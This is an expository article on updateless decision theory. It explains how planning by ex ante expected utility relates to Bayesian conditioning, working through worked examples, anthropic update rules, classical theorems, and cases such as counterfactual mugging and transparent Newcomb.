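# Updating and conditioning in updateless decision theory

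## Updating on evidence and choosing a plan in advance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the world. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action based on the agent's degrees of belief and its preferences over outcomes. Usually the agent learns something before it acts. On the standard account, it updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then takes the action that looks best given the updated beliefs. Alternatively, it could decide in advance how to respond to each possible observation, and then follow that plan when an observation arrives.

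Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, is the view that an agent should follow the plan that would have looked best before the observation, even if it never made a plan. According to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, planning this way and revising after the observation lead to the same behaviour in normal problems but not in some unusual ones. When and why they differ depends on details that the words "learn" and "plan" tend to leave unclear, so the definitions need a little care.

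### Conditioning

Call each complete way things might be a world, w. The prior, P(w), is the probability the agent gives to w before it observes anything. Conditioning, or Bayesian updating, means that after observing o the agent replaces P(w) by

P(w | o) = P(w and o) / P(o),

provided that P(o) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent drops to zero the probability of every possibility that is incompatible with the evidence, and then rescales the remaining ones.

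A walker thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and her barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Her prior covers four possibilities: rain with a falling barometer (0.24), rain with a steady one (0.06), a dry day with a falling barometer (0.14) and a dry day with a steady one (0.56). When she sees the barometer falling, she rules out the two possibilities with a steady barometer and divides the probabilities of the other two by their total, 0.38. Her probability of rain is now 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

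The entry *Conditionalization*, written for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, traces the rule to the idea that what we learn should reflect what we supposed earlier. Before looking, the walker held that rain was 63% likely on the supposition that the barometer was falling. Now that she knows it is falling, she believes that rain is 63% likely. The evidence must be everything the agent has learnt in the meantime, a condition that Bradley (2007) includes in his statement of the rule in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*.

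### Policies and ex ante value

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The walker can make two observations and can take her umbrella or leave it, so she has four policies. To compare them, she needs utilities, numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome. In this example, carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 4.

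The ex ante expected utility of a policy is its average utility across worlds, with the prior as the weights:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. "Ex ante" just means judged from before any observation. Always carrying the umbrella scores −1, and never carrying it scores −1.2. Carrying it only when the barometer falls scores −0.62 (a 38% chance of the bother, plus a 6% chance of the soaking), and carrying it only when the barometer is steady scores −1.58.

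An updateless agent takes the action prescribed by the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility. The updateless walker picks up the umbrella when she sees the barometer falling, because the best policy, which scores −0.62, tells her to do so. She uses the barometer reading to determine which of the policy's actions applies, without revising the odds of rain.

An updateful agent first conditions on the evidence, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. With rain at 63%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of about −2.5, against −1 for carrying it, so the updateful walker also carries it. If the barometer had been steady, she would have put rain at just under 10% and left the umbrella at home. Her behaviour matches the best policy in both cases, and theorems going back to 1954 establish this match for a wide class of problems.

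In the walker's problem, what happens to her on a day when the barometer falls depends only on what she does upon seeing it fall. The formula for EU(π) does not require this. U(w, π) may also depend on what the policy prescribes for observations that the agent does not make in w, for instance because somebody in w has predicted what the agent would have done on seeing something else, and pays accordingly. Yudkowsky uses this distinction to separate updateless theories from timeless decision theory, an updateful predecessor. Updateless theories suit problems where the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input, while timeless decision theory suits only those where the payoff depends on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually got.

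*Coherent care* argues against the view that updateless theory and the older theories don't conflict because they answer different questions, with updateless theory grading policies and the older theories grading actions. It attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's criticism of a related theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) points out that an updateful agent can also have policies among its options. If it can bind itself before the observation, it has nothing to condition on yet, and it will commit to the plan with the best ex ante value. Updateful and updateless agents can choose differently only when the observation comes first and no commitment is in place.

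### Evidential and causal decision theory

An action's expected utility is a probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and those probabilities depend on the action. Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difficulty with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but does not cause it to.

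Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities: it values an action by the utility the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Suppose two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses these payoffs in a more elaborate version of the game. Suppose also that the players are psychological twins, each sure that the other will choose as she does. Each then expects 3 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects, so EDT recommends cooperating.

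Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by its effects. The twins are isolated, so neither can affect what the other does. If q is the probability that the other twin cooperates, CDT uses the same q for both actions. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2, so defecting is better by 2 for any q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the other twin cooperates but does not cause the other twin to do so.

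Ex ante value also has an evidential and a causal version. Cooper and colleagues use the evidential one, in which an agent evaluating a policy assumes that the choices of everyone whose behaviour is linked to its own vary with that policy. For the twins, a policy of cooperating therefore has an ex ante value of 3. Under the causal version, the best policy can depend on how early one imagines the plan being made. They illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a further $1,000 on the table. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, no plan the agent makes after birth can influence the contents, so CDT still favours taking both the box and the $1,000, however soon after birth the agent makes the plan.

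A copy of an agent is another agent whose choice is the same as the first agent's or strongly linked to it. The link need not be causal, since the twins are copies because each one's choice is good evidence of the other's. The link can also be imperfect. Cooper and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right only 75% of the time, taking one box has an ex ante value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both. They also distinguish exact copies, who have all the same observations as the agent, from decision-theoretic copies, who need only act as it does in all the relevant situations. If DiGiovanni is right that people with the same evidence and the same train of thought might still decide differently because of unconscious differences, then agents with the same observations might not be decision-theoretic copies.

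EDT and CDT can value the same bet differently when an agent has copies. Suppose the agent is one of ten perfect copies, each offered a bet that would win $1, and it cares about their total winnings. Under EDT, accepting is worth $10 because if the agent accepts, so do the other nine, while under CDT it is worth only the $1 that the agent's own bet adds, whatever the others do.

### Three rules for learning from "I observe o"

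When several people might be making the same observation, it is not obvious what conditioning on it means. "Someone sees red" describes the world, while "I see red" also describes where the speaker is in it. Philosophers call beliefs of the second kind self-locating, and they fit the formula for conditioning badly. In Bradley's example, someone is certain that it is January and will soon be certain that it is February. Conditioning cannot produce this change because it never lowers a probability of 1.

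The same problem affects beliefs about the world at large. In DiGiovanni's set-up, a world w contains only objective facts, such as how many people there are and what each of them sees, and leaves open which of them is "I". If the agent knew which person in w it was, the probability of "I observe o" would be 1 or 0, depending on what that person sees. Without this knowledge, it has to decide how probable w makes "I observe o", and the rules differ on how to do this. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w and n_o(w) the number who see o. Under each rule, the agent multiplies the prior of w by a weight and then rescales.

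For the self-indication update, the weight is n_o(w). The update comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-indication assumption, under which an observer should reason as if drawn at random from all possible observers. The wiki entry *Self-indication assumption* gives the example of a coin toss that creates one observer on heads and two on tails. Each of the three possible observers gets a probability of 1/3, so tails has a probability of 2/3. Game theorists call this rule generalised thirding.

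The self-sampling update weights each world w by n_o(w)/n(w), the share of observers in w who see o. It assumes, as Armstrong (2011) states in *Anthropic decision theory*, that the observer keeps the standard probabilities for the worlds and treats its position within each world as a random draw from the observers who actually exist there. The weight is the chance that this draw picks someone who sees o. In the coin example, everyone who exists makes the same observation, so the weight is 1 on both heads and tails, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

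Armstrong's statement restricts the draw to a "reference class" of observers, and the weight n_o(w)/n(w) comes from using the widest possible class. A narrower class generally gives a different answer. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that this dependence disappears if one also adopts self-indication. Self-indication multiplies each world's prior by the size of the class in that world, which cancels the class size in the denominator of the weight and leaves n_o(w), as long as the class includes everyone who could have made the observation.

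The minimal update gives a world weight 1 if n_o(w) is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the observer can only rule out worlds in which nobody sees what it sees. Cook's *Anthropics* derives this rule from self-sampling by shrinking the reference class to the observers who share one's exact observation, so that the share becomes n_o(w)/n_o(w). In game theory, the rule is called generalized double halving. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with EDT and pairs generalized thirding with CDT.

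DiGiovanni explains how the rules differ by splitting the probability that I observe o in w into two factors. The first is the probability that I exist in w, and the second is the probability that I am one of those who see o, given that I exist there. If I am equally likely to be any of the observers in w, the second factor is n_o(w)/n(w). Self-sampling sets the first factor to 1, on the view that a world with the right conditions was bound to contain me. Self-indication makes it proportional to n(w), on the view that I was more likely to exist the more observers there were. A defender of the minimal update rejects the assumption that I am equally likely to be any of the observers, arguing that I was never going to be anyone else.

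Self-sampling and the minimal update give the same answer in the coin example, but all three methods give different answers in a slightly richer case. World A has 100 people, 10 of whom see red, and World B has 10 people, 5 of whom see red. You assign the two worlds equal prior probability, and you see red.

| Update | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
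| Self-indication | 10 | 5 | 2:1 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling | 10/100 | 5/10 | 1:5 | 1/6 |
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | 1/2 |

So the same observation can favour A, B, or neither, depending on the rule. The rules also respond differently to changes in the numbers. If A had 900 more people, all of whom saw blue, the self-sampling odds would fall from 1:5 to 1:50 and the other two would not change. The Doomsday Argument, which infers from one's early place among all humans that humanity will probably end soon, relies on this sensitivity to the people who see something else. If instead every person in A had a duplicate, so that 20 people out of 200 saw red, the self-indication odds would double to 4:1 and the other two would not change. If nobody in B saw red, all three rules would give A a probability of 1.

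An updateless agent with a given prior over worlds scores its policies by that prior, so, as DiGiovanni remarks, it does not matter to the agent which of these rules shapes its beliefs. An updateful agent has to pick one, and its bets will depend on both that rule and whether it uses EDT or CDT.

How much an agent can learn from the minimal update depends on how much a world contains. A large world has so many observers and so much randomness that someone makes every relevant observation. This is plausible for an infinite universe, where Armstrong, in *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard*, expects infinitely many copies of each of us. In a small world, some relevant observations are never made, so an agent who makes one of them can rule that world out.

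## When the best plan amounts to conditioning: results from 1954 to 2002

The walker carried her umbrella on the same days whether she followed the best plan or conditioned on the barometer reading before choosing. The two methods would agree even if the numbers in her problem were different. Under four assumptions, the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility always prescribes an action that an agent who conditioned on the observation would also choose.

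### Deriving the agreement

Let o(w) be the observation the agent makes in world w, and let u(w, a) be the utility of taking action a in w. If the policy affects what happens in w only through the action the agent takes there, then U(w, π) is just u(w, π(o(w))), and the formula for ex ante expected utility becomes

EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π(o(w))).

Now sort the worlds by what the agent observes in them. For every world in the group for o, the definition of conditioning gives P(w) = P(o) · P(w | o). The sum then splits into one term for each observation:

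EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, π(o)).

The only part of the policy that affects the term for o is the action it prescribes for o, so the agent can maximise each term separately. P(o) is the same positive factor for every action in the term, so it does not affect their ranking. The agent can therefore choose the action that maximises the inner sum, which is the expected utility that an updateful agent calculates after observing o.

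In the walker's case, the term for a falling barometer is −0.38 if she carries the umbrella and −0.96 if she leaves it. The term for a steady barometer is −0.62 if she carries it and −0.24 if she leaves it. Adding the better term from each pair gives −0.38 − 0.24 = −0.62, the score of the best policy.

If two actions tie after conditioning, they also tie ex ante. When an observation has a prior probability of zero, conditioning on it is undefined, and the action prescribed for it does not affect the ex ante value.

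The derivation relies on these assumptions:

1. The payoff in a world depends on the policy only through the action taken after the observation made there.
2. The policy does not affect which observation the agent makes.
3. The agent takes one decision per world.
4. The agent maximises expected utility with a single prior.

Assumption 1 fails if a predictor pays the agent for what it would have done on a different observation. Assumption 2 fails if, for example, a host invites only people who would bring a present. A guest who values the party at 10 and the present at 3 would rather come empty-handed once she has the invitation, but if that is her policy, she is never invited. Assumption 3 fails if the agent has copies, because a world may then contain several decisions, possibly made after different observations, so it no longer belongs to a single group.

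The formula also uses the same P(w) for every policy, so the agent's action gives no evidence about which world the agent is in. With only one decision per world, EDT and CDT therefore agree here.

### A bet on an urn

An urn contains either 90% red balls or 90% blue balls, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It sees one ball drawn at random and may then bet that the urn is mostly red. The bet wins $1 if the urn is mostly red and loses $5 if it is mostly blue. The agent's utility is the amount of money it wins or loses.

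Suppose the ball is red. The updateful agent raises its probability for "mostly red" from 50% to 90%, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = $0.40, and it accepts.

The updateless agent compares four policies:

| Policy | Contribution from red | Contribution from blue | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only on seeing red | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet | 0.20 | −2.20 | −2.00 |
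| Bet only on seeing blue | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

Betting after seeing a red ball contributes 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.20 to a policy's expected value, because there is a 45% chance that the urn is mostly red and the ball is red, and a 5% chance that the urn is mostly blue and the ball is red. The best policy is to bet only after seeing red, so the updateless agent also accepts.

The bet is worth $0.20 to the agent that evaluates it ex ante and $0.40 to the agent that conditions. The first value is the second multiplied by P(red) = 0.5, so the two agents accept and refuse the same bets. If the possible loss were $L instead of $5, the bet would be worth 0.45 − 0.05L dollars ex ante and 0.9 − 0.1L dollars after conditioning. Both values are zero at a loss of $9, so both agents would accept the bet if the loss were smaller and refuse it if the loss were larger.

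The updateless agent does take the ball into account. It still gives "mostly red" a probability of 50%, and at those odds a bet that it makes regardless of the ball's colour loses $2 on average. But it is considering a bet that it makes only on seeing red, and red balls come mostly from the red urn. The evidence affects the value of the policy through the probability of each combination of urn and ball.

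### Savage's conditional preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about preference. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote the story he used to motivate some of these axioms. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. By the sure-thing principle, he should then buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

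Savage did not make the principle an axiom, because doing so would have required further axioms about knowledge and possibility. One of his formal substitutes, P2, involves only events and plans. According to P2, if two plans pay the same when some event E does not happen, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what that shared payment is. For example, if the agent prefers betting after seeing red to not betting, it should still prefer this even if someone promises to pay it $100 when the ball is blue, whether or not it would have bet after seeing red.

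P2 lets Savage define what an agent prefers given E before it has observed anything. The agent prefers f to g given E if it prefers a plan that follows f on E to one that follows g on E, when both do the same thing elsewhere. If the agent maximises expected utility, the terms outside E cancel, so the comparison depends only on the sum of P(w) times utility over the worlds in E. Dividing this sum by P(E) gives the expected utility after conditioning on E. So a conditional preference in Savage's sense is already a comparison of whole plans using the prior, the kind an updateless agent makes.

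Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 is equivalent to a form of case-by-case reasoning. Savage had already proved one direction of the equivalence. If the possibilities are divided into parts, and replacing g with f on any one part never makes a plan worse when everything else is fixed, then f is at least as good as g overall. The agent with the urn can use this reasoning to find its best policy by deciding what to do on red and then what to do on blue.

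Savage also came close to the idea of an updateless policy when he remarked that one should view an act as a strategy adopted once and for all before birth, as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) recall in *Rationality of Belief*. They think he was half caricaturing his own argument, and that his discussion of "small worlds" (simplified models of a decision, unrelated to the small worlds defined above) suggests he might not have endorsed the extreme reading of the remark.

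### Brown's theorem on updating rules

One can also compare rules for revising beliefs, rather than policies. An updating rule specifies the probabilities an agent will adopt after learning each thing it might learn. In *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, Brown (1976) considered an agent that must choose such a rule in advance, knowing that it will later take whichever action looks best by the probabilities the rule gives it. Brown's theorem states that no rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning, by the agent's present probabilities.

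The proof in Pettigrew's lecture notes *Bayesian epistemology III* (2012) runs the earlier derivation in reverse. If the agent learns E, the action that conditioning recommends is at least as good, by the probabilities conditional on E, as the action any other rule would lead to. Multiplying both sides by P(E) turns the conditional probabilities back into prior ones. Adding up the inequalities for everything the agent might learn gives the theorem. Pettigrew lets the available actions depend on what the agent learns, which makes no difference to the proof.

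*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that conditioning also does strictly better than a given alternative for some sets of actions. Suppose an agent raises its probability for "mostly red" only to 80% on seeing a red ball. It would refuse the bet that loses $5, because at 80% the bet looks worth −$0.20, and refusing costs it $0.20 ex ante. An agent that raised its probability to 95% would accept a bet that loses $12, expecting to gain $0.35, although a policy of accepting this bet after seeing red has an ex ante value of −$0.15.

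The same reasoning works if the agent cares about the accuracy of its beliefs instead of the results of its actions. Pettigrew credits this version to Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who published it in 2006. It requires a measure of accuracy for which expected accuracy, calculated using any set of probabilities, is higher for that set than for any other.

Brown's theorem gives an agent a reason to choose a particular updating rule before it learns anything, but does not by itself give the agent a reason to stick to that rule afterwards.

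### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Economists use two properties, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, to connect an agent's preferences before and after an observation. An agent is dynamically consistent if its earlier and later preferences agree on which plan is best. More precisely, if two plans have the same results whenever an event E does not happen, the agent ranks them the same way before and after learning E. Consequentialism requires that the agent's preferences after learning E depend only on what its options lead to if E is true. According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, this means that past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not happen must not matter. Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes consequentialism as ignoring sunk costs, which makes it sound sensible.

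Together, the two properties imply P2. If two plans agree outside E, dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank them now as it would after learning E. By consequentialism, that later ranking does not depend on the plans' outcomes outside E, so the present ranking does not depend on them either.

Two papers turned this connection into theorems about updating. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, kept Savage's other axioms, replaced the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency, and concluded that the agent has to update by Bayes's rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, started from preferences both before and after learning, and derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms that include dynamic consistency and consequentialism. He presented the paper partly as a formal proof of relations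 that nobody had explicitly proved in a fully subjective setting, one that takes no probabilities as given.

Galanis uses a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn that illustrates how the two properties can conflict. The urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer betting on black to betting on red, and also prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, since the first requires black to be more probable than red and the second requires the reverse.

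Suppose this person learns that the ball is not yellow. Each pair of bets is now a choice between black and red. To be dynamically consistent, she must stay with black if she was choosing from the first pair and with red if she was choosing from the second. The pairs differ only in what they would have paid on yellow, which she can't take into account under consequentialism, so she has to give up one of the two properties. Galanis describes a model in which Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) give up consequentialism by letting preferences after an observation depend on the plan the agent chose earlier and on the other plans that were available.

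Hill (2020) argues that there is no real conflict, because the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly. If he is right, someone with Ellsberg's preferences may not have to choose. But this would not settle how to respond to a predictor, because that problem also arises for agents who maximise expected utility with a single prior.

An updateless agent is dynamically consistent because it ranks policies by the same prior before and after the observation. It can violate consequentialism because, when it decides what to do on seeing o, it considers how the policy would affect every world, including those where it sees something else. Under assumptions 1 to 3, what it does on seeing o has no effect on those other worlds, so its choices satisfy consequentialism. An updateful agent always satisfies consequentialism, but it may abandon its earlier plan when one of these assumptions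 fails.

An updateless agent with a single prior can depart from conditioning even though its preferences over complete lists of outcomes, one for each world, satisfy P2. If a predictor is involved, changing what the agent does on red may also change what it receives on blue. The case-by-case method requires improving the policy for one colour while holding the results for the other fixed, which the agent then cannot do.

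### An agent with several priors

The fourth assumption can fail without predictors or copies. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that a rational agent must have a single prior over possibilities that describe everything relevant. These possibilities also describe any information that might help the agent choose the prior, so the prior has to represent the agent's beliefs before it had that information. This difficulty particularly affects an updateless agent, because it keeps using this prior to evaluate policies however much it has observed.

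An agent without a single prior might use a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such an agent can be better off ignoring relevant information. In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and she knows how common each disease is among such patients. She then learns the patient's address, which may be correlated with the disease, but she has no idea how.

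Suppose two-thirds of these patients have flu, every patient lives in either the north or the south of the city, and the doctor's loss is 1 if she treats the wrong disease and 0 otherwise. These probabilities and losses come from an abstract example in Grünwald and Halpern (2014), *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. The doctor's set contains every joint distribution of address and disease in which flu has probability 2/3.

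Before she learns the address, the best plan is to treat for flu whatever the address is. This has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set, and no plan has a lower worst-case loss. She then learns that the patient lives in the north and conditions each distribution on this. Some distributions make flu certain for northern patients and others make it impossible, so the probability of flu could now be anything from 0 to 1. Treating for either disease has a worst-case loss of 1. Choosing the treatment by tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1/2, which is the best she can now guarantee.

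The same thing happens if the patient lives in the south, so the doctor knows in advance that conditioning will lead her to toss a coin and raise her expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern point out that an agent that conditions a single prior never faces such a reversal, although they mention a claim that this holds only if the agent remembers everything it has learnt. By their account, a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that such an agent, judging by its own prior, should never ignore information.

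The derivation fails here because the worst case for the whole plan is not a combination of the worst cases for each address. If the doctor learns that the patient is from the north, she guards against the possibility that all northern patients have tuberculosis, and she does the same for the south. No distribution in her set makes both possibilities true, since then nobody in the city would have flu. So when she evaluates a complete plan in advance, she doesn't have to guard against both at once.

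Grünwald and Halpern interpret the two evaluations as games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. If the bookie chooses before the address is known, the doctor should follow her original plan. If the bookie chooses afterwards, the doctor should condition and toss the coin. In each game, the same strategy is right before and after the observation, so they see no real inconsistency as long as the doctor knows which game she is playing.

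Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition, called rectangularity, under which conditioning is optimal in advance. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines the probabilities of the addresses from one member with the probabilities of the diseases given each address from any others. The doctor's set is not rectangular because it excludes one such distribution, in which nobody has flu. Without rectangularity, the best plan may be neither to condition nor to ignore the information, as they show with a variation on the Monty Hall problem.

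The conflict also depends on choosing by the worst case. An agent could instead prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the agent's set, a rule associated with the economist Truman Bewley. For such an agent, dynamic consistency is equivalent to conditioning each distribution separately, a result that *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) traces to Bewley and to Epstein and Le Breton. Before learning the address, the doctor would prefer always treating for flu to always tossing a coin. Afterwards, her earlier ranking would no longer guide her, but she would not reverse it. She would have no preference between the two options, because neither would be better under every distribution.

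If the doctor had a single prior over the possible correlations, planning and conditioning would agree again. Suppose she considers every share of flu patients living in the north equally likely, and likewise every share of tuberculosis patients. A northern address then leaves the probability of flu at 2/3, because her prior is symmetric between north and south, so she treats for flu. *When Ignorance is Bliss* gives a formula for updating on past cases, and after one northern patient turns out to have flu, it puts the probability for the next northern patient at 8/11, or about 73%. But Grünwald and Halpern warn that if she adopted this prior only for convenience, conditioning on a few cases could give worse predictions than ignoring the address. The theorems of Good and Brown don't rule this out, because they calculate expected results using the agent's own prior, and a prior chosen for convenience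 may not represent her beliefs.

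## Updateless decision theory and the cases where it departs from conditioning, from 2009

In August 2009 Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong. The post describes an agent that never revises its probabilities, but it did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as *Timeline of decision theory* notes. Dai's agent still responds to evidence, and in ordinary problems it acts as if it had conditioned on it.

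### Choosing the output of a procedure

Dai considers the choice from the position of an AI that knows its own source code, S. The AI receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, its action. It compares outputs by considering what would follow if S returned each of them on X.

Any program that runs S on input X as one of its steps will receive whatever S returns. The choice of output also affects programs containing a different procedure that always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, so the AI affects the universe by choosing the output of S. The AI usually can't trace all the consequences, so Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" module for estimating them. He leaves the module's design as an open problem.

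The AI may not know which program the universe is. Dai therefore gives it a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function over how they all run. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, they reduce to a fixed weight p_i for each program and a utility u_i for how that program runs. The AI then gives each output the score

V(Y) = Σ_i p_i · E_Y(u_i),

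where E_Y(u_i) is the utility it expects from program i if S returns Y on X. It returns the output with the highest score.

Many programs never call S with X and don't depend in any other way on what S would return. Each adds the same amount to every output's score, so the AI can leave them out. Dai points out that the AI doesn't need to set their weights to zero and rescale the others.

The walker with the barometer can be modeled as one of these agents. Her four possibilities become four programs, and only two of them call S with the input "the barometer is falling". When she sees the barometer falling, she compares her actions by their results in those two programs and carries the umbrella as before.

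Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The AI watches all ten balls come out, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the colours that came up. Each possible order of the balls is a separate program, and all the programs have equal weight. If the first ball is red, only the programs whose order begins with red call S with the history "red". The second ball is also red in 4/9 of these, so the AI gets the best average score by answering 4/9, which is the same answer conditioning gives.

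In Dai's sample run, the AI's first five answers are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 1/2. With answers like these it scores about −7.98 in total, whatever the order of the balls. If it ignored the draws and always answered 1/2, it would score −10.

The AI can leave out a program only if nothing in it depends on what S would return on X. A program can depend on this without calling S on X, for instance if it contains a predictor that works out what S would do.

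### Choosing the whole policy

The 2009 version, called UDT1, chooses an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 Dai published a correction, UDT1.1, after finding a coordination game that seemed to defeat UDT1. In the game, two copies with the same preferences receive different inputs and need to return different outputs. For example, one copy sees the number 1, the other sees 2, and they win $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B.

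The copy that sees 1 might expect the other to choose as it does, since both run the same procedure. It then expects to win nothing whether it chooses A or B. Or it might consider the other copy equally likely to choose either letter, which makes A and B equally good. The copy that sees 2 can reason the same way. If both break ties in favour of A, they both choose A and win nothing.

UDT1.1 makes a single calculation that doesn't depend on the input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

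EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

Here E is one way all the programs might run, M(f, E) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility if they do. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and when it receives X it returns f*(X). McAllister notes that an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

The coordination game has four possible mappings from numbers to letters. Two of them assign different letters to the two numbers and win $10, and the other two win nothing. Both copies do the same calculation, so any fixed rule for breaking ties leads them to the same mapping. If the rule picks "A on 1, B on 2", one copy chooses A, the other B, and they win.

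One defence of UDT1 is that an agent with the right mathematical intuition would expect S to return B on 2, and would therefore return A on 1. Critics replied that this builds the answer into the mathematical intuition module without explaining how the agent could find it. An agent that follows UDT1.1 does not need this intuition. The mapping f* is a policy with the highest ex ante expected utility, so the agent is updateless in the sense defined at the start.

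### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had already described a case where the best policy differs from the one that conditioning gives. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted in March 2009, an imaginary being called Omega tosses a fair coin. Omega is honest and can predict what you would do. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You know nothing about this until Omega tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

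A policy of paying has an ex ante value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has a value of $0. An updateful agent conditions on tails and so gives heads a probability of zero. It then expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses.

This breaks the first assumption behind the agreement between planning and conditioning, that the payoff in a world depends on the policy only through the action taken after the observation made there. The only action to choose is π(tails), what the policy prescribes on tails, and it affects the payoff in both worlds:

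EU(π) = ½ · u(tails, π(tails)) + ½ · u(heads, π(tails)).

An updateful agent that has seen tails maximises only the first term. In the walker's problem it could safely drop the terms for other observations, because its present action had no effect on them. In this problem the second term is $5,000 higher if the agent would pay.

Dai wrote the mugging as a program in his 2009 post, with heads and tails swapped. The AI starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, for an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950. Paying is better even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as Omega is more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment from an agent that would pay than from one that would refuse, because $100 is 1% of $10,000.

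If you had known about the offer before the toss, you could have bound yourself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you turn Omega down. CDT and EDT would approve of such a contract in advance, but without one they would refuse to pay once the coin has landed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore calls them dynamically inconsistent. An agent that pays is dynamically consistent but violates consequentialism, because it pays for the sake of a result it knows did not happen.

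### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The small box always contains $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one behind. If Omega never makes a mistake, the four policies have these results:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What the agent sees | Winnings |
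|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the small box | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | Leave the small box | Empty | $0 |

An updateless agent leaves the small box when the large one is full. An updateful agent that sees a full large box conditions on the million being there and takes both boxes, because it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. This case violates the second assumption, that the agent's policy does not affect which observation it makes, because an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one.

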